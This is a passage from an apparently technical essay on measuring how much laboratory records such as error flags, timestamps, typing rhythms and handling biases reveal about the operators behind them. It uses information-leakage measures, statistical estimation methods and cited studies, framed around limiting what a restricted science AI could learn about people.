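A record can reveal something about people it does not describe. *Connections between g-leakage and the Dalenius desideratum* (Smith, 2014) illustrates this with the usual example, which comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Someone who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can work out his height from a database of Lithuanian women's heights, although he is not in it. Bordenabe and Smith, in *Correlated secrets in quantitative information flow*, call this Dalenius leakage, after the statistician Tore Dalenius.

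In 1977, Dalenius suggested giving up on eliminating disclosure and instead weighing the amount of disclosure against the benefit of the statistics. Dwork later credited him with the goal that a database should reveal nothing about a person that could not be learned without it. Smith went back to the 1977 paper and concluded that this attribution was unfair.

The error flag can leak information about a supervisor who never touched the instrument. Suppose Lee is on duty for 70 percent of the runs by A, B and C but only 10 percent of D's, and Novak covers the rest. An observer who can't see the flag should always guess Lee and will be right 55 percent of the time. A flag makes D more likely, which raises the probability of Novak to 64 percent. An observer who guesses Novak for flagged runs and Lee for the others is right 55.5 percent of the time, so the flag leaks 0.013 bits about who was on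 duty.

Information about the supervisor reaches the record through two channels, one from supervisor to operator and another from operator to flag. Alvim and colleagues proved that the leakage through such a chain cannot exceed the last channel's largest min-entropy leakage under any prior, which is 0.043 bits for the flag. Mestel later replaced this upper bound with an exact formula for the worst possible correlation, which is the same sum of column maxima as in maximal leakage. No correlation discovered later can therefore raise the leakage above 0.043 bits. This is useful to a designer, who cannot list every fact about people that an AI system might connect with an operator.

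Bordenabe and Smith proved that protecting against arbitrary correlations is equivalent to protecting against arbitrary gain functions. A gain function that looks too strange to matter may therefore correspond to an ordinary guess about a correlated fact.

The bound depends on the supervisor affecting the flag only through the choice of operator. If Novak makes people nervous and they make more mistakes, the table of four operators is incomplete and its bound no longer applies. The solution is to define the secret to include everything about people that affects the record, such as who ran the experiment, how tired they were and who was watching.

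This is easier than it sounds for a yes/no flag, because its maximal leakage depends only on the highest and lowest error rates:

L(S→R) = log₂ (1 + highest rate − lowest rate)

If the designer can show that the error rate stays between 0.5 and 10 percent for every combination of operator, tiredness and supervision, the flag leaks at most log₂ 1.095 (0.13) bits about any fact concerning the people involved. The designer doesn't need to know which combination produces which rate.

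### Rare records that reveal a lot

Maximal leakage allows for every aim, but it still averages over records. Issa and colleagues state this openly. Their designer accepts an event that gives the secret away, provided it is rare enough. *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* (2025) warns that such averages can badly underestimate the risk when some records are improbable, and uses a measure called pointwise maximal leakage instead. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the same reason for using it. For a particular record r, it is

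log₂ [max p(r|s) / p(r)]

An unflagged record has a pointwise leakage of 0.011 bits. A flagged record has a pointwise leakage of log₂ (0.04 / 0.0175), or 1.19 bits, because the flag is 2.3 times as common for D as overall.

A comparison with another log shows what the average can hide. Suppose the same four operators use a log that prints the operator's name in one record out of a hundred, at random, and is otherwise blank:

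| Measure, in bits | Error flag | Name in one record out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.0060 | 0.020 |
| Channel capacity | 0.0072 | 0.020 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Maximal leakage | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Pointwise maximal leakage of the most revealing record | 1.19 | 2 |

The flag and the log have the same min-entropy leakage and the same maximal leakage, although the flag never identifies anyone for certain and the log does so 1 percent of the time. Mutual information distinguishes them, as does the gain function of a cautious observer who can decline to guess. That observer learns nothing useful from the flag but gains 0.01 bits from the log, because a printed name is always worth using.

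### Choosing a measure

Mutual information is the natural measure of how much better an AI system could predict people after training on a record. Liao, Kosut and colleagues (2018), in *A Tunable Measure for Information Leakage*, explain that it fits an observer who updates a set of probabilities and whose loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. Binz and colleagues scored Centaur with this loss. However, the designer must know the prior to calculate mutual information, and a low average may hide an occasional complete disclosure. Channel capacity does not require a known prior, but it assumes the worst one, which may be unrealistic, and it still sets no useful limit on the chance of a lucky guess.

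Min-entropy leakage suits a designer who worries that someone will name the operator of a particular experiment. Its result is easy to explain, since most people understand "three extra correct names in 400" more easily than "0.006 bits". However, it can be zero even when the record clearly changes each candidate's probability of being the operator, and it doesn't measure partial knowledge, which may be enough to manipulate someone.

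A gain function is better when the designer can describe a specific danger, such as a system that looks for the least careful auditor. The result is only as good as that description. Alvim and colleagues note that a person's favourite dish may seem harmless today but become sensitive if researchers later link it to a disease.

Maximal leakage has the strongest case as a certified bound because it needs neither a prior nor a list of dangers, and it also covers correlated facts. However, it can rule out harmless records, as with the bell curve of durations, and it can be too loose when an observer needs only an approximate answer. *Minimax Quantile Bounds via Information Measures* (Esposito, 2026) shows that maximal leakage gives the exact chance of success when the observer must identify one of several equally likely values. The paper also constructs a case in which the observer must get most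 of a long list of yes/no facts right. In that case, maximal leakage gives no useful limit, even though the chance of success shrinks towards zero. Building a rough model of how people behave is closer to this second task.

Liao and colleagues offer a family of measures that runs from mutual information to maximal leakage as a single setting increases, and Esposito's better limit comes from a closely related family. These may eventually give tighter bounds for human models, but someone would have to justify the choice of setting. Until then, a designer could certify maximal leakage and report it alongside the pointwise figure for the most revealing record, so that a log that occasionally prints a name is not mistaken for an error flag. Both figures require the entries of the channel table, which a real laboratory would have to estimate from a limited number of records.

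## Estimating leakage from real records

A laboratory that knows who made each of its records can estimate the channel table by counting. Someone reading another laboratory's study usually has only a summary figure, such as the share of variation that operators account for or how often a program named the right operator. They can convert the share of variation into an upper limit on the leakage in bits, and the program's accuracy into a lower limit.

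### From a share of variance to bits

Variance is the average squared distance of measurements from their mean. Many studies split it into a part that comes from differences between operators and a part that comes from everything else. Let r be the operators' share. Suppose each measurement X is the operator's own average plus noise, and the noise follows the same bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, for everyone. One measurement then reveals a limited amount about who the operator was:

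I(S;X) ≤ −½ log₂(1 − r)

To see why, let the total variance be σ², so that the noise has variance (1 − r)σ². A Gaussian quantity with variance v has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πe·v), the maximum for that variance. The entropy of the measurement is therefore at most ½ log₂(2πe·σ²) before the observer knows the operator. Once the observer knows the operator, only the noise is uncertain, and its entropy is ½ log₂(2πe·(1 − r)σ²). Subtracting this from the earlier bound gives the limit.

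| Operators' share of the variance | Most that one measurement reveals |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.007 bits |
| 5 percent | 0.037 bits |
| 10 percent | 0.076 bits |
| 20 percent | 0.16 bits |
| 50 percent | 0.50 bits |
| 90 percent | 1.66 bits |

The earlier example of step durations, which revealed half a bit, had a share of 50 percent.

The limit can be too low when the assumptions about noise don't hold. If two operators have the same average but one is much more erratic, r is zero, yet an unusually long duration is still more likely to come from the erratic one. The limit can also be far too low when the noise isn't Gaussian. Suppose A always takes exactly 59 or 61 seconds and B exactly 59.1 or 61.1. The operators' share of the variance is 0.25 percent, which converts to 0.002 bits, but every duration identifies the operator, revealing a full bit.

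Small studies also tend to overstate r. If 20 operators who don't differ at all make 200 measurements in total, chance differences in their averages account for 9.5 percent of the variance on average. Unless the study corrects for this, the conversion gives 0.07 bits of leakage when the true value is zero.

### From a classifier's accuracy to bits

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Suppose it chooses among M equally likely operators and is wrong with probability e. Fano's inequality, which limits how well an observer can guess from a given amount of information, also works in reverse:

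I(S;R) ≥ log₂ M − h(e) − e · log₂(M − 1)

Here h(e) is the entropy of whether the classifier is wrong. Someone who has the classifier's answer and wants to identify the true operator must first find out whether the answer is right, which takes h(e) bits. If it is wrong, M − 1 candidates remain, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. The rest of the original log₂ M bits must have come from the record, since it was the classifier's only input.

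With 20 operators, an accuracy of 5 percent is chance level and converts to zero bits. An accuracy of 10 percent converts to at least 0.03 bits, 50 percent to 1.20 bits and 90 percent to 3.43 bits.

The true leakage can be much higher than the figure calculated from accuracy. The log that prints the operator's name in one record out of eight lets an observer name the right person 16.9 percent of the time, which converts to 0.14 bits, but the log leaks 0.54 bits. Accuracy doesn't show that some of the guesses were certain. A table of how often a program mistook each class for each of the others preserves more of the information. *Pattern Recognition Software and Techniques for Biological Image Analysis* (Shamir, Delaney and colleagues, 2010) includes such a table for a program that sorted images of mouse livers into four age groups. If the age groups are equally common, the program's accuracy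 of 69 percent converts to 0.61 bits, while the full table gives 0.65.

The formula can overstate leakage when some operators are much busier than others. If one of 20 operators made 80 percent of the records, a program that always names that person is right 80 percent of the time. The formula gives 2.75 bits, although the program never looks at the record. Replacing log₂ M with the entropy of the operators' actual shares corrects this. The result is then zero if the other 19 operators made equal numbers of the remaining records. Shamir and colleagues recommend using classes of equal size or averaging the accuracy over classes.

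A test on few records also needs a margin of error. If a classifier picks the right operator out of 20 for 100 of 200 new, independent records, its long-run accuracy is at least about 44 percent with 95 percent confidence. The laboratory can then claim to have shown about 0.95 bits of leakage instead of 1.20.

### When the classifier fails

A classifier that does no better than chance may just be a poor classifier. The error rate that matters for safety is the Bayes risk, which is the error of an observer who knows the whole channel table and uses it perfectly. *F-BLEAU* (2019), which describes a tool for estimating leakage from classifiers' errors, explains that some methods approach the Bayes risk as the number of examples grows without limit. But no method can guarantee how close it will be after a given number of examples, because for any two methods, which one learns faster depends on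 the system. The practical advice is to try several methods and keep the one that converges fastest.

One of the tool's methods classifies a record using the most similar records in its training data. This often works well for times and other measurements, but *F-BLEAU* includes an artificial system in which similar records lead to the wrong classification. In a laboratory, one operator might start runs only on even minutes and another only on odd ones. The start time would reveal a full bit about who the operator was, but a program that compared each run with runs a minute earlier or later would keep picking the wrong person.

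*Quantifying Side-Channel Leakage in Public Metrology Releases* (2026) applies the same caution to published measurement data, using a test on labelled data that the model has not trained on. The test measures how much more probable the model makes the right answer than the wrong one, and confirms a leak only if the lower confidence limit of the average advantage is above zero. A failure to confirm a leak applies only to that fitted model. Fano's inequality can't settle whether the data leaks either, because, as *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) points out, it doesn't predict how well a real attack will do.

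So if the developer of a restricted science AI trains a classifier to find operators in the data and it fails, the developer has learned little about what a larger model could find there.

### Why counting finds leaks that aren't there

A laboratory with its own labelled records can count how often each operator appears with each kind of record and put the frequencies into the formula for mutual information. The result is usually too high. Even if operators and records have nothing to do with each other, some operators will by chance have slightly more morning runs than others, and the formula treats every such difference as information. For N records the average excess is roughly

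(operators − 1)(bins − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where the bins are the categories of record. With 20 operators, 24 hourly bins and 1,000 records, this is 19 × 23 / 1,386, or about 0.32 bits. A real leak of 0.51 bits, as in the example of the day and evening teams, would not stand out much against that. The error flag's leak of 0.006 bits is far smaller, and with four operators and two possible records, chance alone produces as much until the laboratory has about 360 records.

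Finer bins make the problem worse. If the laboratory counts start times to the millisecond, almost every time will occur only once, and so with only one operator. The estimated leakage is then 4.32 bits, as if the start time identified everyone perfectly, even if the operators chose their start times at random. Merging the hours into three shifts cuts the average excess to 0.03 bits. But merging discards information, and Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha warn in *Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage* that ignoring some of what an observer could see gives only a lower limit on the true leakage.

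### Corrections and permutation tests

The simplest correction subtracts the expected excess and replaces any negative result with zero. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues add a test for whether anything leaks. If nothing does, 2N times the uncorrected estimate, calculated with natural logarithms, follows a chi-squared distribution. An estimate that would be unusual under that distribution is evidence of a leak, and the same theory gives confidence limits for the size of the leak.

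A test of the method on Mixminion, a program that reorders emails to hide who is writing to whom, gave an uncorrected estimate of 0.023 bits after 1,000 trials. A system with no leak could easily have produced an estimate as high as 0.0355 bits, so the test found no evidence of a leak. A further 10,000 trials, which also recorded the number and size of the data packets, gave a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.0414 bits. The method needs independent trials, and many more of them than there are combinations of secret and observation.

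The laboratory example has 480 combinations of operator and hour, and only about two records for each. According to the chi-squared curve, if operator and hour are unrelated, one data set in 20 will appear to leak more than 0.35 bits. But if all operators and hours are equally common, the exact average for unrelated data at this size is about 0.36 bits, slightly more than the approximate formula gives. A test with a 0.35-bit threshold would therefore raise a false alarm for more than half of such data sets.

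A permutation test doesn't depend on that approximation. The analyst shuffles the operators' names among the records and recalculates the leakage. Shuffling breaks any real link between operator and hour but keeps the number of records for each. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much leakage appears by chance in these data. If fewer than one shuffle in 20 reaches the original estimate, there is reasonable evidence of a leak. The analyst can then subtract the average over the shuffles from the original estimate to correct it. Operators often do several runs in a session, so the analyst should shuffle names between whole sessions. Otherwise the test counts ten similar runs from one morning as ten separate pieces of evidence.

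Corrections can also make an estimate too low. *Accounting for Missing Events in Statistical Information Leakage Analysis* (Lee, Minocha and Böhme, 2025) compared methods on 88 combinations of program and sample size, treating the result of a million runs as the true value. Plain counting always overestimated the leakage. Subtracting the standard correction underestimated it in 57 percent of cases, mostly because the samples had missed many possible pairs of secret and observation. Lee and colleagues adapted a method from ecology that uses the number of species seen only once or twice to estimate how many a survey missed. Their best version underestimated the leakage in 8 percent of cases, although the standard correction was more accurate in the largest samples. For a designer who wants an upper limit, an underestimate is the more dangerous error, so the uncorrected count is worth reporting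 as well.

### How many records a guarantee takes

Confidence limits that hold for any channel require a very large number of records. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) gives limits that hold for any probabilities and any sample size, provided the records are independent and the number of categories is finite. For 20 operators and 24 hourly bins, the formula requires about 40 million records to estimate the leakage to within 0.1 bits with 95 percent confidence. With 1,000 records, the interval spans the full range from zero to the maximum of 4.32 bits.

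Stefani and colleagues say their intervals aren't particularly tight. In their test with 100,000 samples from a simple two-way channel, the basic interval was 0.30 bits wide, a refined version was 0.034 bits wide, and the narrowest possible was about 0.012 bits wide. The number of records the formula gives is therefore certainly enough, but fewer may be enough too.

Maximal leakage is also hard to estimate because it counts every possible operator equally, however rarely they work. Suppose a fifth person makes one run in 100,000 on the instrument with the error flag and triggers the flag every time. The maximal leakage rises from 0.043 to 0.99 bits, but a sample of 1,000 records has only a 1 percent chance of including that person. Issa and colleagues proved that, for this reason, no finite number of records is enough for a reliable estimate unless the designer knows a minimum share of the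 work for every operator.

With a known minimum, their formulas give the number of records that is enough for a reliable estimate. If all 20 operators work equally often, 5.6 million records are enough to estimate the maximal leakage of the 24 hourly bins to within 0.1 bits with 95 percent confidence. A designer who only needs the estimate not to be too low by more than 0.1 bits needs about 550,000 records. This smaller requirement rises to about 28 million if the rarest operator makes one run in 1,000.

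Proving that a leak is large is hard too. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) shows that any lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for every distribution can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. To certify twice as many bits, an analyst needs roughly the square of the number of records. This matters for secrets with hundreds of bits, but it is no great obstacle for the identity of one of 20 operators, which has at most 4.32 bits.

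These results favour channels that the designer controls over those that must be estimated. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, take this approach with image models trained with added noise. Before training, they calculate the most that it can reveal about one image, using only the amount of noise at each step and the chance that the step includes any given image. They use a sample only to estimate how varied the images are, with a cautious confidence limit. Together, the two figures limit how well anyone can reconstruct a training image. For one collection of celebrity faces, at a setting where the model still classified 96 percent of test images correctly, the average error of any reconstruction method must be at least about half that of the best guess made without the model.

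### Telling people apart from their equipment

Even an accurate estimate may measure the wrong thing. In *Protein abundances can distinguish between naturally-occurring and laboratory strains of Yersinia pestis*, Merkley, Sego and colleagues (2017) pooled protein measurements from 137 cultures of the plague bacterium, mainly to tell wild strains from laboratory strains. Their classifier did so with at least 96 percent accuracy. When they shuffled the labels 10,000 times, its accuracy against the shuffled labels stayed between 30 and 62 percent. Retraining the classifier after each shuffle would have been a stricter test, but the gap is wide.

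They then trained the classifier to identify which of two facilities had processed a sample, and it was right more than 98 percent of the time. One facility handled 78 of the cultures and the other 59, so that accuracy implies at least 0.84 of a possible 0.99 bits about the facility. One version of the classifier needed only four proteins.

The classifier could have succeeded by recognising differences other than how the two groups of staff worked. The first facility's samples had been killed with ethanol and most of the second's with urea, and the facilities also differed in how they broke open the cells, in their instruments and in the instrument settings. Their research projects differed too. Of the second facility's 59 cultures, 41 came from one laboratory strain and its mutants, grown in media never used for the first facility's cultures. Merkley and colleagues offer only anecdotal evidence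 that results vary with who prepares the samples.

If each operator works at only one facility, a record that identifies the facility also narrows down who made it, so those bits count towards the leakage about identity. But like the badge numbers in the earlier example, they contain no information about how people behave.

To separate the effect of operators from the effects of instruments, projects and shifts, a laboratory has to rotate every operator through all of them in random order. Suppose operators account for 5 percent of the variance in a measurement, instruments for 30 percent and noise for the remaining 65. If everyone always uses their own instrument, the analyst can measure only the combined share of 35 percent, which converts to at most 0.31 bits. After rotation, the analyst can compare operators on the same instrument, where they account for 5/70 of the variance, and the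 limit falls to 0.05 bits. Rotating shifts similarly separates the habits of people who prefer to work evenings from the effect of the evening on everyone.

With four operators, three instruments, two projects and two shifts, full rotation takes at least 96 runs, because there are 48 combinations and the laboratory needs at least two runs of each to measure the noise. If the effects simply add up, a balanced selection of combinations is enough. Shamir and colleagues, who warn that image classifiers can recognise the microscope or the person who used it, suggest a check that takes less work, which is to image the same untreated controls in every session. If a program can tell the controls apart with 55 percent accuracy and the treatments with 85 percent, something other than the treatment is leaking, but the treatment accounts for most of the signal. To look for leakage about people, a laboratory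 could give every operator the same control sample and run a permutation test that shuffles names only among runs that share an instrument, project and shift.

In an old archive where only one person ever used a given instrument, no analysis of the records alone can separate the person's effects from the instrument's.

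## What timestamps and work rhythms reveal about operators

Almost every laboratory file contains a timestamp, which can leak information about the operator even when nobody can separate that person from their instrument. The time of day shows when someone was working. An observer needs two timestamps to calculate how long they took over a step. Fine rhythms, such as the intervals between key presses or the movements of a hand on a control, show how someone moves, but only equipment that records many events per second captures them.

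Ordinary instrument files contain times of day and sometimes durations. Many of those durations depend only on the machine. A mass spectrometer set for a 35-minute run takes 35 minutes whoever starts it, so information about the operator is more likely to be in the gap before the next run, when someone has to change the sample.

### Limits set by the clock

A record cannot reveal more bits than its own entropy, so the precision of a clock limits what one time of day can reveal about anything:

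| Time of day recorded as | Possible values | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One of three shifts | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Hour | 24 | 4.58 bits |
| Minute | 1,440 | 10.5 bits |
| Second | 86,400 | 16.4 bits |

A timestamp carries the maximum number of bits only if all its possible values are equally common. If every run starts within the same eight-hour day, a start time recorded to the hour carries at most 3 bits, and one recorded to the second carries at most 14.8 bits. The date adds at most 8.5 bits if the records span one year.

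Identifying one of 20 operators takes 4.32 bits, which is more than a shift label provides, but a timestamp recorded to the hour could in principle be enough. Finer timestamps matter mostly for secrets with more possible values, and for an observer who wants to match the record to another file.

The same arithmetic applies to durations. If the gap between runs lasts between 10 and 40 minutes and the clock records seconds, the gap has 1,800 possible values and can hold at most 10.8 bits. The timing of individual actions has a much higher limit because every action adds another interval. A clock that ticks every 15.6 milliseconds divides half a second into 32 values, or 5 bits, so 100 such intervals could hold up to 500 bits, though most of that would be noise.

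### Working hours

Programmers' commit logs are among the closest available substitutes for laboratory logs. A commit is a saved change to a program's code, stored with its author and time. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2018) analysed over 700,000 commits from 86 open-source projects and one Finnish company. The researchers calculated the share of commits in each hour of the week for the 1,108 most active developers and grouped people with similar patterns. About two thirds belonged to two groups that kept office hours, one about an hour later than the other. The rest worked mostly between noon and midnight, and also at weekends.

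A commit time shows when someone saved their work, which may be long after they started it, so Claes and colleagues compared commits with chat logs at the Finnish company. The two were strongly correlated (0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the start of the working day differed by only 15 minutes. This is reassuring, but the check covered nine developers at a company with unusually regular hours.

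Claes and colleagues sorted 275 of the Firefox browser's most active developers into three groups by working hours and looked up who was paid. In the group with the most regular office hours, 90 percent were paid, compared with 88 percent in the middle group and 50 percent in the group that worked mostly outside office hours. Knowing a developer's group therefore provides about 0.09 bits of information about whether the developer was paid, out of a possible 0.67.

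That figure relies on a history of at least 147 commits per person, and a single commit reveals less. The group with regular hours made 72 percent of its commits between 10:00 and 18:00 on weekdays, and the middle group made 53 percent. An observer who knows only whether one commit fell within those hours gains about 0.03 bits about which of the two groups made it.

People tend to keep their own daily rhythms over time. Aledavood, Lehmann and Saramäki (2015), in *On the Digital Daily Cycles of Individuals*, compared people's calls, texts and emails over two consecutive four-week periods. On average, a person's daily pattern in one period was closer to their own pattern in the other than to other people's. *Daily rhythms in mobile telephone communication* (2015) found the same for 24 people's calls over successive six-month periods, even though they left school and started university or work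 during that time.

People's daily routines may differ only modestly. In *Quantifying the Persistence of Daily Routines*, Luong and Aledavood (2026) sorted the days of 1,086 people into about eight types and compared how often each person had each type. Among American information workers, the average distance was 0.116 between two halves of one person's record and 0.148 between different people. This suggests that a person's routine varies over time nearly as much as it differs from someone else's. The distances can't be converted into leakage from a timestamp, though, because the types also depend on sleep, movement and phone use.

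Laboratory workers also have less choice about when they start. An instrument booking, a locked building or a sample that needs 47 minutes of incubation can set the time, which would hide personal habits. But fixed shifts can make the time of day more revealing than it is for programmers.

*Exploring Scientists' Working Timetable* (2013) used pooled article download times to study when scientists in different countries work. On weekdays, downloads in the United States rose steadily from 08:00 to 16:00, with no sign of a fixed lunch hour, while Canadian downloads dipped after noon. Such findings depend on which log is used. *Scientists are Working Overtime and at the Weekends* (2021) found that scientists appeared to take weekends off in download data from the publisher Springer, but not in data from the pirate library Sci-Hub. Similarly, a model trained on one laboratory's start times might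 pick up the building's opening hours instead of people's own habits.

The time of day may also be a clue to a temporary state such as tiredness. Claes and colleagues cite research on three open-source projects in which commits made between midnight and 04:00 contained more bugs than others. In a commercial project, however, the worst hour was 20:00. An observer would probably need to know the local working day to infer much about tiredness from a late timestamp.

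### Time zones

A set of timestamps in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference time, can show roughly where people live. Della Negra, Cinelli and Samory (2026), in *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years*, tested this on 1,134 Reddit communities, each devoted to a particular place. They counted each community's activity by hour of the day in UTC, then gave it the time zone of the community with the most similar hourly pattern among those whose location they already knew. The match was exactly right 74 percent of the time, and the average error was 0.48 hours. A few thousand comments, or less than a month of activity, were enough to reach 95 percent of the best performance.

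The study's baseline, guessing at random in proportion to how common each time zone was, succeeded 13 percent of the time. That rate equals the sum of the squared shares of all the zones, so the most common zone had a share of at most √0.13, or 36 percent. An observer who always named that zone would be right no more often than that. The activity pattern at least doubled that observer's chance of being right, so its min-entropy leakage was at least 1 bit.

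That bit concerns a whole community, and Della Negra and colleagues make no claim about individual users, but the same reasoning can expose a small group. Aledavood and colleagues mention news reports from 2014 about an Iranian hacking campaign that was discovered through the timing of its activity, which dropped during lunch hours in Tehran and nearly stopped on Thursdays and Fridays, the Iranian weekend.

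A laboratory's location is rarely secret, and its files often state it, so time zones matter more when a developer has removed site names from pooled records. Even then, the daily cycle itself may be the more relevant leak for a model of humans. Della Negra and colleagues also tried a simple rule that assumes activity is lowest at 4 a.m. local time, and its average error was only about an hour. The rule works because people in most places sleep at similar local times, and a system could learn that from start times with no names attached.

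The method gets a place's time zone wrong when the people producing the timestamps live elsewhere. It placed the community about Pyongyang in a badly wrong time zone because outsiders, often in the United States or Europe, wrote the posts. The log of a remotely operated laboratory might likewise reveal where its operators live instead of where its instruments are.

### Exact times and matching records

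Precise times reveal the most to someone who already knows part of what happened. In *Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining*, Nuñez von Voigt, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues (2020) studied 12 public event logs, which list the steps in a process and when each one happened. One log covers 1,049 hospital patients with suspected sepsis and has an average of 14 entries per patient, such as registration or a blood test.

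Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues found that four random entries with their exact times were enough to single out every patient in a log of 1,049. If each patient is equally likely, the four entries supply all 10.03 bits needed to identify one. When the researchers kept only the date, four entries singled out 31 percent of patients. Those entries supply at least 3.1 bits on average, and probably more, since entries that match several patients still rule out many others. In 11 of the 12 logs they studied, more than 62 percent of cases were unique. The other log had no unique cases, mainly because it recorded only dates and few kinds of step.

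The calculation assumes that the observer already knows the four entries and that the patient is in the log, so these bits measure how well the entries pick out a row, not how much the log reveals to an observer who starts with nothing. Even someone with the true times would have trouble using the sepsis log, because its publishers shifted the times to protect patients.

The cases in the logs are patients or applicants, and a laboratory's equivalent would be a sample. Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, reorganising some logs around the employee who handled each case, which would be closer to measuring leakage about operators. Matching records across files could matter for a restricted science AI if only one of the files gave names. For example, a notebook entry with a username and an instrument file without one might record the same start time to the second. The developer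 would then have to remove the name from the notebook, or the link between the files, to keep the instrument file anonymous.

### Typing rhythm

Typing reveals much more about identity than working hours do. In *Privacy-Preserving Population-Enhanced Biometric Key Generation from Free-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, Šeděnka, Balagani and colleagues (2014) asked 486 volunteers to type answers to questions in two sessions on different days. Their software measured how long people held each key and how quickly they typed common pairs of letters. They wanted to generate a cryptographic key that only the same person's typing could later recover.

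Their best version had an "entropy" of 99.95 percent, a figure that compares the variety of the stored typing profiles with the greatest possible variety. It doesn't measure leakage, because everyone could have a different profile on the first day and still be hard to recognise on the second.

With eight-minute samples, the system wrongly accepted another person 5.5 percent of the time and wrongly rejected the right person 3.6 percent of the time. If the right person and an impostor are equally likely to be typing, the decision provides 0.73 bits about who it is. This test only checks a claimed identity. If someone compared one sample with all 486 profiles, the system would accept about 27 wrong people on average at these error rates.

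Other experiments tested identification among many candidates. In *Keystroke Dynamics for User Identification* (2023), a program picked the right typist out of 148 people with 78 percent accuracy. By Fano's inequality, that is at least 4.9 bits out of 7.2 if everyone contributed equally. *Keystroke Dynamics* (Shadman, Wahab and colleagues, 2023) describes Mondal and Bours's study of online exams, which reached 89.7 percent accuracy among 64 students. On the same assumption, that is at least 4.9 bits out of 6.

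Identifying one of 20 operators takes only 4.32 bits, so typing rhythm could plausibly identify nearly everyone in a small laboratory. But most laboratory records keep the finished text and the time someone saved it, not the typing rhythm. A notebook program would have to log individual key presses to leak this much. Even then, the samples would often be shorter than those in the exam study, where each student typed at least 500 keystrokes per exam. An operator who enters a temperature and a sample number types perhaps a dozen.

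### Steering a robot

Movement can identify an operator within a second. In *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied people who used a remote-controlled surgical robot for suturing, needle passing and knot tying. The system recorded their movements 30 times a second. The study reports accuracies above 80 percent for all three tasks using one-second segments of movement.

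"Authentication" usually means confirming a claimed identity, but these accuracies come from choosing among people. Yan and colleagues trained a set of models on each person's gestures, then assigned every segment to the person whose models fitted it best. The collection includes eight people, but the tests used only those with five complete recordings of a task, so the program never had to choose among all eight. A separate test in virtual reality had ten people:

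| Task | People | Accuracy | Bits needed to identify someone | Least that one second reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing | 7 | 92.8 percent | 2.8 | 2.2 bits |
| Needle passing | 2 | 91.8 percent | 1.0 | 0.6 bits |
| Knot tying | 5 | 81.1 percent | 2.3 | 1.2 bits |
| Virtual reality | 10 | 70.1 percent | 3.3 | 1.4 bits |

The last column uses Fano's inequality and accounts for some people contributing more segments than others. For suturing, Yan and colleagues also list how often the program mistook each person for each of the others, and this table gives 2.3 bits. Five-second segments raised the accuracy for suturing only to 94.8 percent, so one second already contained most of the available information about identity.

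The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of segments, because each segment overlaps almost completely with the next, and all 113,749 suturing segments come from 35 recordings of seven people. In the virtual reality test, everyone provided all their data on a single day. Yan and colleagues expect fatigue, stress and growing skill to change how people move, so accuracy might be lower after a few months.

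An ordinary instrument file contains no comparable movement data. The closest laboratory equivalents are remote-controlled manipulators and demonstrations that people record to train robots. *TRIP-Bag* (2026), which describes a portable system for recording such demonstrations, found that the two robot arms met in a different zone for each user, even with the same task and surroundings. But one user's zone also moved when a change in equipment height altered the user's posture. A program that seems to recognise an operator's style may therefore be partly detecting the height of the equipment.

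### When a scheduler or robot starts the run

Automation can make some timestamps uninformative about the operator. Suppose someone loads 12 samples and the software immediately starts a 35-minute run on the first, then runs the others one after another. The first start time shows when that person was in the laboratory. The other 11 start times follow from the first, so they reveal nothing more about the operator, even though the log covers seven hours.

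If a scheduler assigns start times without regard to who submitted the job, the start time alone reveals nothing about the operator. But the log may also record when the operator submitted the job, which reveals as much as the time of a manual start would. Where the FDA's rule on electronic records applies, the laboratory can't simply delete the submission time from its audit trail.

A robot that carries out a fixed protocol also removes most of the operator's influence on the duration and rhythm of its steps. People may still affect the timing when they write the protocol, refill supplies or deal with a fault. If a robot jams at 02:00 and resumes at 08:10, a reader of the log can guess when someone arrived for work. The gap may be easier to notice than in a manual log, because the other intervals are so regular. A remote-controlled robot still reflects how its operator moves, and the surgical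 study identified people by the movements they used to control a robot.

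## What errors and handling differences reveal about operators

Two people can follow the same protocol at the same hour and still leave different traces, because they make different mistakes and handle samples slightly differently. A mistake is a single event, such as putting a sample in the wrong tube, and the laboratory may log it with an error flag. Handling differences are small, consistent shifts, such as a habit of pipetting 1 percent too little, and nobody logs them because nobody notices them.

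An error flag reveals little per record because it almost always has the same value. In one hospital laboratory described below, staff rejected 1.28 percent of tests. A yes/no flag with that frequency has an entropy of 0.10 bits, so it can't reveal more than 0.10 bits per record on average about anything, even if one careless person caused every rejection. The few flagged records may reveal much more, like the 1.19 bits in the earlier example with four operators. By contrast, a pipetting bias affects every measurement a person makes, so every record is evidence of it.

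A developer can delete an error flag, but a handling bias is part of the scientific result and remains when the metadata is gone.

### Experimenters and their mice

Some of the best evidence on handling differences comes from mice, which react to the people who test them. *Automated Home-Cage Testing as a Tool to Improve Reproducibility of Behavioral Research?* (Richter, 2020) recounts a 1999 experiment in which three laboratories tested the same eight mouse strains under carefully matched protocols and got very different results. One suspected cause was that each laboratory had its own experimenters. The experimenter in Edmonton was highly allergic to mice and wore a respirator for every test.

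In 2002, Chesler and colleagues searched a large archive of tests of how sensitive mice are to painful heat. According to Richter, they found that season, time of day, order of testing and cage crowding affected the results, but that the experimenter mattered even more than the mouse's genotype. This ranking can't be converted to bits without the underlying shares of variance.

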